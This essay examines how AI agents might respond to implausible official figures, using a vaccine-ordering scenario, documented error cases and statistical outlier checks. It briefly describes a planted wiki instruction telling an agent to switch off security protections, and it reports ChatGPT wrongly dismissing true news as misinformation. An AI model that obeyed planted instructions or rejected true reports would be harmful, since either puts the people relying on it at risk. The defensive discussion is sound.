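# How autonomous agents should respond to implausible figures from authoritative sources

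## What is an agent to do with an official number it does not believe?

AI agents are computer systems, usually built on a large language model, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as placing orders, sending messages and editing files. Many of these tasks start from a number that somebody else has published, such as a price index, a dose or a count of cases. When an official number is far from anything the agent had reason to expect, the agent has to choose whether to act on it. Clerks, auditors and statisticians have long faced the same choice, and agents now face it because organisations are giving them this kind of work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

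Suppose a city's health department uses an agent to buy vaccine against an infectious disease. Every week the national health ministry publishes the number of new cases, and the agent uses that number to decide how much to order. For two years the weekly count has stayed between 310 and 490, with an average of 400. This week the ministry reports 4,120.

Someone at the ministry may have typed a zero too many, so that an ordinary 412 became 4,120. Or the ministry may have changed what it counts: perhaps it used to include only cases that a laboratory had confirmed, and now adds every case that a doctor suspects. Or the disease is spreading, and about ten times as many people fell ill this week as in a normal one. (There are other possibilities. The agent may have misread a table and taken the total for the year as the count for the week, or someone may have tampered with the page.)

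If the figure is a typing error, the city needs its usual supply. If the counting method has changed, the city probably still needs its usual supply, but the agent's idea of a normal week is out of date, and next week's figure will look just as odd. If there is an outbreak, the city needs far more vaccine than usual, and soon. The figure is the same in all three cases, so the agent needs other evidence to tell which explanation is right. What it should do in the meantime depends on how probable each explanation is and how much harm each mistake would do.

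### Basic terms

Definitions of "agent" differ between fields, and Staufer and colleagues decline to add another. To be included in their index, a product had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, pursue high-level goals through several steps, choose its own tools and have write access to a computer, and handle incomplete instructions. For the present question, it is enough to define an agent as an AI system that takes actions, such as ordering, sending or editing, with little step-by-step human direction. Acting matters because the vaccine agent places the order itself, whereas a chatbot that repeats a wrong case count does harm only if a reader acts on it.

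An authoritative source is a document or system whose figures people normally accept without checking, such as a statistical bulletin, a company filing or a medical order, whether or not those figures are accurate. The FAO, the food and agriculture agency of the United Nations, places its standard on data editing within a general model of statistical production in which an office checks the incoming data and then checks the results before release. A published figure from an office that works this way has passed both checks, which is a reason to take it seriously even when it looks wrong. A ministry that rushes out a weekly bulletin may not do both checks.

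A prior expectation is the range of values a reader thinks likely before seeing the figure, with the probability given to each. For the vaccine agent nearly all of the probability falls between about 300 and 500 cases. Some of it has to fall much higher, because detecting outbreaks is a large part of why anyone publishes such a bulletin, and an agent that gave them no chance at all could learn nothing from the bulletin in the week when it mattered most. ("Expect" and "believe" are shorthand here for how the system weighs the possible values when it selects an action. Staufer and colleagues use "choose" and "pursue" with the same reservation.)

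An implausible figure is a number far outside the range the reader expected before seeing it, whether or not it is true. Whether a number is implausible therefore depends on the reader. An epidemiologist who had spent Monday on the phone with three overcrowded hospitals would not be surprised by 4,120 cases. Implausible is also much weaker than impossible. The agent can reject a report of minus 12 cases on sight because a case count can't be negative, but it can't reject 4,120 the same way, since many circumstances could make that number correct.

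### Possible responses

The agent can act on the figure and order for 4,120 cases. It can assume the ministry meant 412, substitute that figure, and order for it. It can ignore the bulletin and repeat last week's order. It can hold the vaccine order and carry on with the rest of its work. It can verify the figure against evidence that does not depend on the bulletin, such as hospital admissions. Or it can escalate the decision to a responsible person, such as the department's head of purchasing. An agent might combine some of these, for example by holding the order while it verifies the figure and escalating with whatever it has found.

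Substituting and ignoring would lead to nearly the same order this week, since 412 is close to the average. But only substituting adds a number of the agent's own to the city's records. The ministry never published 412, and the next reader may well take it for official.

Substituting a figure also takes more evidence than it seems to. The FAO divides data editing into identifying errors and correcting them, which statisticians call imputation, and acknowledges that the two are sometimes hard to separate. The vaccine agent has good reason to separate them, because it can have grounds to doubt 4,120 without having grounds to believe 412. If the ministry has changed its definition, the agent would be replacing a correct count with an invented one. An office that edits its own incoming data can often go back to whoever supplied them, whereas the city's agent would be editing somebody else's finished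 result.

Holding may be harmless for an hour, but the city's routine order is also due, and in an outbreak every day of holding is a day without extra vaccine. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and they count it as a fault when Claude asks more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. Escalation can also lose its effect if used too often. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for the models behind ChatGPT, warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything. A head of purchasing who gets forty queries a day will probably approve the one about 4,120 cases without checking it.

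### Over-trust and false distrust

Over-trust is accepting a wrong figure as true. If a typist added a zero to the bulletin's figure and the agent orders vaccine for 4,120 cases, the city has a cold store full of vaccine that may expire before anyone needs it. False distrust is rejecting or holding up a correct figure. If the outbreak is real and the agent dismisses the number as a misprint, the clinics run short.

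An agent can avoid false distrust by believing everything the ministry publishes, or avoid over-trust by rejecting every surprising number. Counting only one kind of mistake therefore reveals little about an agent's judgement.

Both terms describe outcomes, so an agent can reason well and still make either error. An agent that queries the ministry and waits an hour for the answer before ordering has technically held up a correct figure, though few people would blame it. The change in counting fits neither term well. In that case 4,120 is a true count of something, and the mistake is reading it as ten times the usual amount of illness. The effect on the vaccine order is much the same as that of over-trust.

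ChatGPT gave a public example of false distrust after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Hours after the capture, the magazine *Wired* asked several AI products about it, and ChatGPT's answer, as Columbia Journalism Review recounts, began "That didn't happen." According to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the chatbot went on to explain the true report away as "confusion" caused by sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. *Wired* called such answers expected behaviour, since a model's training data stop at a certain date. That can't be the whole explanation, because every such model has a cut-off date and, as Marcus notes, Claude and Google did not make the mistake. Presumably it mattered whether a product searched the web before it answered. The episode shows only that this kind of failure happens, since it concerns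 one event and a handful of products, and no one had given ChatGPT an official document to read.

### How an agent's position differs from a clerk's

A human clerk in the purchasing office could read the same bulletin and make the same mistakes, but would probably have heard the news that morning and would almost certainly mention the bulletin to a colleague.

The agent's knowledge of the world, by contrast, stops at its training date unless it looks things up. Its expectation about case counts may still be current, because it rests on two years of bulletins that the agent can read on the spot. But the agent lacks the context that might make 4,120 unsurprising, such as the news that a neighbouring country closed its schools last week. It can easily mistake this gap for evidence against an outbreak, even though its training data would not mention an outbreak that began after the training date.

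An agent may also have nobody to ask. Askell and colleagues point out that some businesses run Claude in automated pipelines with no human user present, and that Claude cannot always verify claims, gather more information, take time to reflect or consult trusted colleagues before acting. When a user is present, their role varies. Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale on which the user may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Escalation is straightforward when the user is an approver, but if the user is an observer who reads the log once a week, the agent has to hold the task until the next reading.

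Speed and scale also matter. The agent can place an order seconds after the bulletin appears, before anyone at the ministry has noticed a misprint. If a hundred cities run the same agent, all hundred are likely to respond in the same way. Together they could order more vaccine than the manufacturer has or, in a real outbreak, all fail to act. Human clerks in those cities would disagree, and some would ring the ministry, so the error would come to light. Askell and colleagues describe Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". They have in mind many users sending the same message, but the description applies at least as well to many agents reading the same bulletin.

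Askell and colleagues conclude from these differences that Claude should keep a strong presumption in favour of conventional, expected behaviour, and should prefer raising concerns or declining to proceed over drastic steps of its own. They also advise raising a concern before a task begins, since a half-finished job can do more harm than one that is finished or never started. Their example is an agent that finds signs of fraud by the business it works for, and there the advice is fairly clear. It is less clear for the vaccine agent, because conventional behaviour could mean ordering from the ministry's number, as in every other week, or ordering the usual quantity. For two years both led to the same order, but this week they differ by a factor of about ten, and the presumption does not settle which to choose. The agent can still follow the advice to raise its concern early, provided that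 someone is there to hear it.

### Documents as information and as instructions

A source can have the authority to be believed or the authority to give orders, and the two are easy to confuse here. The ministry's bulletin has a great deal of the first kind but, by default, none of the second.

Developers of AI models have written mostly about the authority to give orders, because attackers hide commands in web pages and files, hoping an agent will obey them. OpenAI ranks instructions by origin, with its own fixed rules first, then those of the developer who builds the product, then those of the user. File attachments and tool outputs have "no authority by default", and the model is to treat any instructions in them as information. Askell and colleagues likewise say that if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take note that the email contains them rather than simply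 carry them out. So if the ministry's bulletin included the sentence "all cities should triple their orders", the vaccine agent would learn what the ministry recommends but would not be bound to follow it.

"No authority" here means that the bulletin cannot give the agent commands, which is no reason to doubt its case count. There is less guidance on credibility. Askell and colleagues allow that Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and ask for more scepticism towards unreliable websites. A health ministry is surely closer to the trusted tool, but that does not settle whether a figure ten times the average is clear evidence of a fault or the kind of real increase that the ministry exists to report.

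Information can also function as an instruction. If the city has told its agent to order whatever quantity the bulletin implies, it has delegated authority to the bulletin, which OpenAI permits, and a misprint can lead directly to a mistaken purchase. OpenAI does tell its models to lean towards asking before any potentially costly action when a user seems to have made a mistake, or when the origin of an instruction is unclear. In one of its examples, an attacker has altered a company wiki page so that it directs the reader to switch off security protections, and the model should ask about the page before acting on it. A case count with one zero too many is harder to catch, since nothing about it looks hostile and the user's own instruction contains no mistake. OpenAI has since revised the document that contains this guidance, and its *Model Release Notes* for August 2026 list clearer guidance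 on false or unsupported premises among the changes, which is closer to the vaccine agent's problem.

OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details while controlling the effects of their actions on the world. The size of an order is one such detail. One way to control those effects is to agree beforehand on how much the agent may spend and when it must stop for approval. With a sensible spending limit, the vaccine agent would have to stop before buying ten times the usual quantity. The limit would not help if the outbreak were real but the agent took 4,120 for a misprint and placed its usual order, which would be well within budget.

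## How often are official figures wrong, and when were unbelievable ones right?

How strongly the vaccine agent should suspect a misprint in the ministry's 4,120 depends partly on how often official figures are misprinted. There is no single rate, because researchers have variously counted errors per field typed, per spreadsheet formula, per tagged number and per document. Most of these rates also include mistakes too small to make a figure implausible.

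### Measured error rates

Copying mistakes are best documented in medical research, where staff enter patients' details into a database and a reviewer later compares the entries with the originals. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and, after dropping nine outlying results, pooled their error rates, meaning the share of inspected values that were wrong. The rate was 0.29% when one person typed in the data, 0.14% when two people typed it independently and a third settled any differences, and 0.74% for optical scanning. Staff seem to make mistakes much more often when finding and interpreting values than when typing them. The rate was 6.57% when they first had to find the values in patients' medical records, and individual studies of that method ranged from 0.7% to almost 28%.

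These rates are rough. Garza and colleagues warn that differences in counting alone can change a rate by a factor of two or more. In *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture*, Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham (2008) traced values from the original source to the database in trials that collected data electronically, and found 14.3 errors per 10,000 fields, about the same as for double entry.

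At the single-entry rate, a ministry clerk who typed one case count a week would get one wrong about every six and a half years. Only some of those mistakes would be an extra zero, and a colleague might catch it before publication. But most published figures are calculated, and the calculation can add errors of its own. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites two surveys of spreadsheets in everyday use. One found errors in an average of 5.2% of cells, and the other, later and larger, found them in 1.79% of 270,722 formulas. Few such errors are very large. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), researchers went through 25 spreadsheets with the people who had built them. Of 66 errors whose relative size they could compare, 47 changed the result by less than 10% and four by more than 100%.

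Company filings offer more direct evidence about published figures. The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires companies to file their accounts in XBRL, a format in which every number carries a machine-readable tag. The magazine CFO reported that, in the first years of this requirement, an automated check found 18,695 mistakes among more than 1.6 million tagged numbers in about 3,400 filings, a rate of just over 1%. The program could not detect every type of mistake.

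Rates per filing look much worse, since the same 18,695 mistakes average more than five per filing. *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors* summarises an older analysis by the data company Calcbench, which found a wrong plus or minus sign in about half of filings and a wrong scale, such as 5 for 5,000, in 8% to 12%. XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble* reports that the committee that writes checking rules for American filings more recently found at least one error in 34% of them, though many of the errors were minor. None of these rates gives the chance that one particular number is wrong by a factor of ten. Counts of "issues" are even less informative about wrong numbers. European regulators flagged 222 issues in 3,103 digital filings, but XBRL International's *Reporting under the microscope* lists late publication and the wrong file format among the common ones.

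Changes of definition may be a more frequent cause of odd-looking company figures than misprints. Martin (2026), in *Reclassified to Conform*, examined 2,826 annual reports from 200 randomly chosen American companies. Where every part of a total carried a number, the parts added up 98.7% of the time. But in 17% of 6,103 pairs of consecutive statements, Martin's method detected that the company had split, merged or otherwise rearranged its lines, and 194 of the 200 companies had done so at least once. Apple's cash flow statement shows how confusing this can be. In its 2021 report, the line "Other" for the year 2020 was minus 126 million dollars. In its 2022 report, the same line for the same year was plus 754 million, because Apple had moved 880 million from the sale of stock into it. Both figures were correct. (The 17% is a share of whole statements, each with many lines, so it can't be set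 directly against the 1% of tagged numbers.)

An agency can also publish other people's mistakes. Auditors tested 46 data elements across 134 of the SEC's own spending transactions and found 132 errors. The SEC caused only 12 of them, and the rest came from outside systems that supplied it with data.

### Lyft's extra zero

On 13 February 2024, after the stock market had closed, the ride-hailing company Lyft published its results in a press release that forecast its profit margin would widen by 500 basis points, or five percentage points, over the year. The real forecast was 50 basis points, or half a point. Readers who knew the previous year's margin had good reason to hesitate. That margin was 1.6% of the value of customers' bookings, according to Shares magazine, so the real forecast implied 2.1% and the printed one 6.6%, about four times the previous year's margin.

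Lyft's press release gave an earnings margin gain of 500 basis points instead of 50, and traders bought the shares anyway. The share price rose from around $12 to $19.70, according to CNN (2024), and Mufarech (2024), in *Lyft’s monumental ‘clerical error’ in a press release sent its shares soaring*, gives the rise as 67%. Lyft corrected the figure on its call with analysts shortly afterwards. Erin Brewer, the chief financial officer, had the correct number in her prepared remarks and told the analysts that the press release was wrong, as Bloomberg News reported in *Lyft Corrects Earnings Margin Gain to 50 Basis Points From 500* (2024). A spokesperson blamed a clerical error.

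Shares magazine reported that the shares lost most of their gain within an hour, while the trade publication CFO Dive reported that they lost about half of it. The shares still rose 35% the next day, presumably in part because the results really were good. CFO Dive's report of the correction also gives 50 basis points as ".05%", which is a tenth of the correct value.

### A hundredfold error in the price of health

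The deworming error lasted much longer. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* is a reference work from a joint project of the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies. It put the cost of treating children for intestinal worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life year, or lost year of healthy life. That made deworming the second most cost-effective intervention in the book. An article in *The Lancet*, a consortium of large charities and several charity evaluators all cited the figure.

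One of those evaluators was GiveWell, whose staff came to doubt the figure because it did not fit what they knew about the treatment and another study had estimated $280. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) describes months of correspondence with six scholars before the staff obtained the spreadsheet behind the number. It contained five errors. Correcting them raised the estimate to $326.43, about 96 times the published figure. The people who made the original estimate confirmed the major errors.

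Most of the error came from one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. Whoever built the spreadsheet had used the number of children at risk of the impairment as the number who had it, which overstated the cases about twentyfold. They had also applied the number of cases expected among a million schoolchildren to a group of about 209,000, which inflated the rate roughly another fivefold. As a result, the calculation implied that about 22% of Latin American schoolchildren had the impairment, when the correct share was about 0.23%. The severity assigned to the impairment was also nearly twenty times too high, because someone had swapped two entries in the official list of severity weights.

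A short calculation shows how far off this was. If 22% of the region's 110 million schoolchildren had the impairment at that severity, they would lose 11.2 million years of healthy life annually, whereas the official estimate for all symptoms of the infection in the same children was 31,000. Outsiders could not make that comparison while the 22% was in an unpublished spreadsheet.

GiveWell had already found a separate misprint in the same book. One page gave the cost of treating schistosomiasis, another worm disease, as $3.36 to $6.92, but the correct range, printed elsewhere in the book, was $336 to $692. By coincidence, the two wrong figures, $3.41 and $3.36, nearly agreed, so comparing them would have reassured a reader. GiveWell thought the calculations behind its corrected figure of $326.43 were too harsh on deworming, and its own best estimate was $30 to $80.

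### A safe dose ten times too low

In 2024, researchers from the campaign group Toxic-Free Future and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam reported detecting flame retardants and other toxic chemicals in 85% of 203 black plastic household items, such as kitchen utensils and toys, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Your black plastic kitchen utensils aren’t so toxic after all* (2024). According to Kowatek's *The Study That Called Out Black Plastic Utensils*, the researchers estimated that a person cooking with a moderately contaminated utensil would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of BDE-209, a flame retardant. They compared this with a safe limit of 42,000 nanograms for an average adult. The limit should have been 420,000, as the trade magazine Resource Recycling explains, so the estimated intake was about 8% of the limit, not 83%.

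Presumably few readers had any idea what a safe daily dose of BDE-209 would be, so an intake just below the limit looked worrying but believable. News outlets urged people to throw out their spatulas, and one published a guide to replacements. Redoing the calculation of the limit was enough to expose the mistake, but the journal didn't post its correction until December, some weeks after the coverage.

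The lead author, Megan Liu, called the error a typo and said it did not affect the results. That is fair for the chemicals her team detected, which do not depend on the limit, but much less convincing for the danger to cooks. The chemist Joe Schwarcz, quoted in Newser's *Maybe It's Not Time to Chuck Black Spatulas*, thought the subject deserved attention but would not discard a utensil over a risk of this size.

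### Ireland's 26% growth

Some figures that looked just as absurd were correct. In March 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office estimated that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced in the country, had grown by 7.8% in 2015. Its briefing, *Quarterly National Accounts* (2016), marked the result as preliminary and subject to revision. On 12 July the office revised the figure to 26.3%. It called growth on that scale unprecedented among the economies of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

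An agent that checked the 26% growth figure against everyday economic activity would probably have rejected it. The Central Statistics Office's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016), a statement issued the day after the release, shows that personal consumption rose 4.5%, employment 2.6% and retail sales volume 8.2%. An agent that checked trade instead would have found the figure easier to believe, since exports had risen 34.4%, according to Fora's *The second-best eurozone economy grew 5% in 2015*. Much of the increase came from aircraft purchases, corporate restructuring and companies moving assets to Ireland, as RTÉ explained in *Economy grew by 'dramatic' 26% last year after considerable asset reclassification*. These can add a great deal to GDP while creating few jobs.

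In its statement, the office stood by the figure, which it had compiled under international rules, but conceded that GDP did not always help people understand the Irish economy. It promised to convene a group to look for better indicators. Confirmation therefore took a day, although it came from the same office that had published the number. Economists cited by Fox News (2016) criticised the figure as a distorted picture of the economy, which is different from saying that the office had miscounted. The government did use the figure, and the finance minister said that the revision would affect the country's debt and deficit figures. The estimated debt-to-GDP ratio fell from 88% to 80%.

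The figure was therefore right as a measure of GDP but a poor guide to how much better off Irish people were. An agent setting a budget for the unemployment office would have been wrong to treat 26.3% as a misprint or to assume that jobs had grown at anything like that rate.

### Did NASA throw away the ozone hole?

The discovery of the ozone hole is often used to warn against rejecting surprising data. In the version in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA scientists had programmed their computer to ignore satellite readings outside the expected range. They found the low readings only when they went back through the records, after the British scientist Joe Farman had measured low ozone from the ground.

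*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), by the NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters, gives a different account. Before the discovery, scientists expected total ozone overhead to change by only about 1% per decade. NASA's software estimated this total by comparing each satellite measurement with 21 standard atmospheric profiles, whose totals ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units (a measure of how thick the ozone layer would be if compressed). The software flagged values far outside that range because it could not process them reliably. The climate science blog RealClimate puts the lower threshold at 180 units. A large share of the Antarctic readings for September and October 1983 fell below it.

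NASA was about nine months behind and did not process those data until June 1984, or August according to RealClimate. According to Bhartia and McPeters, staff noticed the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They first suspected the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. Then they compared its readings with those from a long-reliable ground station at the South Pole, which had recorded about 300 units, a normal value and roughly double the satellite's measurement.

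The station's readings were wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, as RealClimate explains. The NASA team had to wait until October 1984 for the next season's readings from the Pole, which agreed with the satellite. This confirmation came about four months after the data were processed and a year after the original measurements. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference planned for the following August, but Farman and his colleagues published first, in May 1985.

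The two groups could have made contact sooner. In October 1983 Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin wrote to ask NASA whether satellites could confirm his readings of around 200 units. The letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite instruments, and in any case nobody had processed the relevant data yet.

So NASA did not throw the data away, and its scientists noticed the low readings before Farman published. The software did, however, exclude the flagged readings from its normal results until the team extended its profiles to lower values. Farman was more critical of NASA than Bhartia and McPeters are, saying in an interview quoted in the comments on RealClimate that it was flagging something like 70% of the October data without telling anyone. But he agreed that NASA had kept the readings, and he thought its scientists knew about them by around January 1985. Bhartia and McPeters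 have an obvious interest in defending their team, but the conference summary is better evidence for their account than anyone's memory, because the team submitted it five months before Farman's paper appeared.

NASA's first public map of the ozone hole appeared in *The New York Times* in November 1985. Bhartia and McPeters think the discovery greatly helped persuade governments to accept a phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, although planning for one had already begun.

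### Kinds of error

A unit error attaches the wrong unit or scale to the right digits. *Structured Digital Reporting* (2026), from the FRC, Britain's accounting regulator, lists earnings per share among the most common sources of error in tagged company reports, with £45 tagged where the company meant 45 pence. Companies typically make this mistake by applying one scale to a whole table. The printed page still looks right, so an agent that reads the data file can meet an absurd number that no human reader of the report sees. XBRL US (2025) relays an SEC warning about a company that reported shares worth $78 million on the page and $78 in the tagged data. The SEC staff's *Scaling Errors Between Entity Common Stock Shares Outstanding and Common Stock Shares* (2020) describes filings in which one count of the company's shares had three more zeros than another.

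Decimal errors add, drop or misplace a digit or a decimal point, as in Lyft's press release. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) gives an example of $800 million becoming $8 billion. Sign errors turn a gain into a loss or the reverse. They are easy to make in tagged accounts because the tagged sign can differ from the printed one. For example, tax paid is printed in brackets, like a negative number, but companies have to tag it as positive, as the FRC explained in *Structured digital reporting* (2025).

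In a period error, the figure belongs to a different date or length of time. Some American companies put a year-end date on the mid-year value of their shares, and the deworming spreadsheet had one symptom lasting a twentieth of a year when the source gave twelve months. A definition error is a correct count of something other than what the reader has in mind, such as children at risk rather than children who are ill. In a transcription error, a number is copied wrongly or put in the wrong place. Martin found that the software company Palantir had attached three years of genuine figures to the wrong lines of its accounts, so none of them need have looked strange by itself.

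### Kinds of true surprise

An implausible figure can be right because the world has changed faster than anyone thought possible, as the ozone layer did. A few very large transactions can also move a total that normally reflects millions of small ones, as in Ireland. Sometimes a better figure has replaced a provisional one, and the reader's expectation may rest on the weaker number. The reader's knowledge may also be out of date.

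Past records are a poor guide to how often such surprises happen. NASA's standard profiles stopped at 200 units because they came from earlier measurements, and the vaccine agent has much the same problem with its two years of quiet bulletins. The error rates above are not enough to calculate the probability that 4,120 is a misprint, which also depends on how often real outbreaks produce such a count.

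## How can an agent tell that a figure is out of line?

A figure of 4,120 is clearly odd when two years of bulletins have reported values between 310 and 490. An agent that reads thousands of figures a day needs a rule for detecting such outliers, including in less regular series. Most rules compare a figure either with earlier values of the same series or with other figures in the same document.

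### Comparison with earlier values

A figure's z-score is its distance from the average divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the average. Analysts often flag z-scores beyond 3. Suppose the ministry's weekly counts have an average of 400 and a standard deviation of 40. A count of 460 has a z-score of (460 − 400) / 40 = 1.5, which is unremarkable. The new figure of 4,120 has a z-score of (4,120 − 400) / 40 = 93.

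The method fails when the extreme value is included in the data used to calculate the average. Suppose the agent has only ten weekly counts, including the latest: 360, 370, 380, 390, 400, 410, 420, 430, 440 and 4,120. The last count raises the average to 772 and the standard deviation to about 1,177, so its score is (4,120 − 772) / 1,177 = 2.8, and it passes. No value among ten can score above 2.85, so 41,200 would pass as well.

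Leaving the newest figure out of the calculation solves that problem, but old mistakes can still distort the result. If a misprinted 4,000 from last year is still in the two-year file, the standard deviation rises from 40 to about 355. A real jump to 1,000 cases then scores 1.6 instead of 15.

A more robust version replaces the average with the median, or middle value, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances from the median. For the same ten weeks, the median is 405. Most values are 5 to 45 away from it, the new count is 3,715 away, and the median distance is 25. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data and gives 37. The new count now scores 3,715 / 37, or about 100. This method can work even when nearly half of the values are wrong. But if a price has been the same in most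 weeks, the MAD is zero and the agent can't divide by it. Neither method allows for seasons, so an agent reading influenza counts should compare January with earlier Januaries.

Errors by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 are easiest to see on a logarithmic scale. The base-10 logarithm counts factors of ten, so it is 1 for 10, 2 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. For the bulletin, the logarithm of 4,120 / 400 is 1.01. An ordinary count with an extra zero would fall between 3,100 and 4,900, or between 0.89 and 1.09 on this scale, so 4,120 fits but 1,700, at 0.63, does not. Adding or dropping a digit also moves the logarithm by about the same amount, in opposite directions. On the ordinary scale, 4,120 has a z-score of 93, while 41 in place of 412 has a z-score of only −9.

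A base-10 logarithm close to a whole number only hints at a misplaced decimal point, because an outbreak can also multiply cases by ten. In the deworming estimate, the ratio of the corrected cost to the published one has a logarithm of 1.98, but the error had a different cause.

The check that needs the least computation is to divide the new figure by the previous one. If last week's count was 400 and the new count is 10.3 times as large, an agent with a limit of 5 would stop. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that used a similar rule. One agent had to average hourly geomagnetic readings from three files. Its code treated the first row of data as column headings and then joined the files wrongly, which made the table grow 260-fold. The software raised no error. A rule that allowed at most fivefold growth caught the problem on a sample of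 100 rows, without another call to a language model.

The limit has to suit the series. Ireland's GDP growth of 26% in one year astonished economists, but a fivefold limit would not have flagged it. With small counts, the same limit can flag ordinary changes, since a rise from one case to six exceeds it but may reflect only one infected household. And if a misprint makes one week's count ten times too high, a normal count the next week looks like a fall of 90%.

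### Checks within the document

A document often contains enough information to check its own figures. Suppose the bulletin also lists 130, 95, 112 and 75 cases for the ministry's four regions. These add up to 412, not the printed 4,120, which is a strong reason to suspect the total. If they had added up to 4,120, a typing error in the total would be unlikely, but the regional counts could still be wrong, because a spreadsheet formula carries a wrong entry into the sum. The agent also has to allow for rounding, since three equal shares printed as 33.3% add up to 99.9%.

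Text and tables can also contradict each other. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company report that puts passenger growth at 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in the table. In the ministry's case, a sentence reporting a 3% rise on last week's 400 would imply a figure of 412.

How many errors such checks catch depends on which relationships somebody has written down as rules. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, took the accounts of 43 large American companies and made many altered copies, each with one wrong number. A program with 15 rules, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity, caught 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms, though Panda had made sure that the clean accounts satisfied those rules. At the strictest setting, the program caught errors of almost any size if a rule covered the altered number, and missed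 them otherwise.

Panda then extended the program to 30 rules. It caught every error, but it also flagged every clean set of accounts. One added rule required capital expenditure to equal all the cash a company spent on investing, which also includes acquisitions and other items missing from the data. An agent that invents its own consistency checks can easily make this mistake by assuming that its data includes every line of the accounts.

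### How statistical offices edit data

Statistical offices receive forms from thousands of businesses and households and can't examine each one by hand, so they write rules, known as edits, that every form should satisfy. *Automatic error localisation for categorical, continuous and integer data* explains that these offices treat a record that breaks a rule as containing an error and a record that breaks none as error-free. They make the second assumption for convenience, but a form with every amount in the wrong unit can satisfy all the rules.

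A broken rule doesn't show which number is wrong. Most automatic editing in official statistics builds on a method that the statisticians Fellegi and Holt published in 1976, according to *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* (2016). Their method changes the fewest fields needed to make a record satisfy every rule.

Suppose a hospital reports 30 confirmed cases, 12 suspected cases, a total of 420 cases and 150 patients seen. The confirmed and suspected cases must add up to the total, and the total must not exceed the number of patients seen. The record breaks both rules. Raising the confirmed cases to 408 would fix the sum but leave more cases than patients, as would raising the suspected cases to 390. Changing the number of patients would not fix the sum. Changing only the total, to 42, satisfies both rules, so by the principle, the total is the wrong field.

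With only the first rule, changing any one of three fields would work, and the principle gives no basis for choosing among them. Offices can break such ties by giving higher confidence weights to the fields they trust more, then minimising the total weight of the altered fields instead of their number.

By 2016, Statistics Netherlands had used this approach on business statistics for over a decade. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* reports that the results differed systematically from those its staff produced by editing the same data by hand. One likely weakness of counting fields is that a single human mistake can affect several of them. Swapping two entries, for example, is one mistake but counts as two changes.

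Statistical offices use selective editing when they lack the staff time to check every suspicious value. They score each one and send only those with the highest scores to a person. *Selective Editing Using Contamination Model* describes how Statistics Lithuania tried several versions of this method on a quarterly survey of service companies. The score was the difference between the reported and predicted values, multiplied by a measure of suspicion and by a sample weight, which is the number of businesses that one respondent represents.

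Suppose one clinic reports 90 cases where the office predicted 40, represents only itself, and has a suspicion of 0.9. Its score is 50 × 1 × 0.9 = 45. Another clinic reports 30 cases where the office predicted 20, represents 20 similar clinics, and has a suspicion of 0.5. Its score is 10 × 20 × 0.5 = 100. Staff should ring the second clinic first, although the first clinic's report looks stranger.

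The FAO also recommends working from the top down, comparing totals with outside sources or past values and then closely examining only the items that contribute most to a suspicious total. An agent can use both ideas. It has no sample weights, but it usually knows what depends on a figure. The 4,120 determines this week's vaccine order, whereas the same error in a table of counts from ten years ago would not affect anything the agent is about to do.

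### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a detector flags 99% of wrong figures and passes 99% of correct ones, and an agent runs it on 10,000 figures, 10 of which are wrong. The detector will probably flag all 10 wrong figures, but it will also flag 1% of the 9,990 correct ones, or about 100. Only about 10 of the roughly 110 flagged figures will be wrong.

The proportion of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate of errors. If 100 of the 10,000 figures were wrong, close to the rate in early tagged company filings, the same detector would raise 198 alarms, and half of them would be real. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because, with 10 errors in 10,000 figures, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

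A higher cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If the data followed a bell curve exactly, a z-score limit of 3 would flag about 27 of every 10,000 correct figures, and a limit of 5 would flag fewer than one in a million. Real series usually produce extreme values more often than that. Adding a second check can work better if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the agent applied another 99% detector to the 110 flagged figures, about 10 real errors and one false alarm would still be flagged.

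These calculations count every flagged but correct figure as a nuisance, even though some are news, such as case counts from the first week of an outbreak.

### How well language models notice bad values

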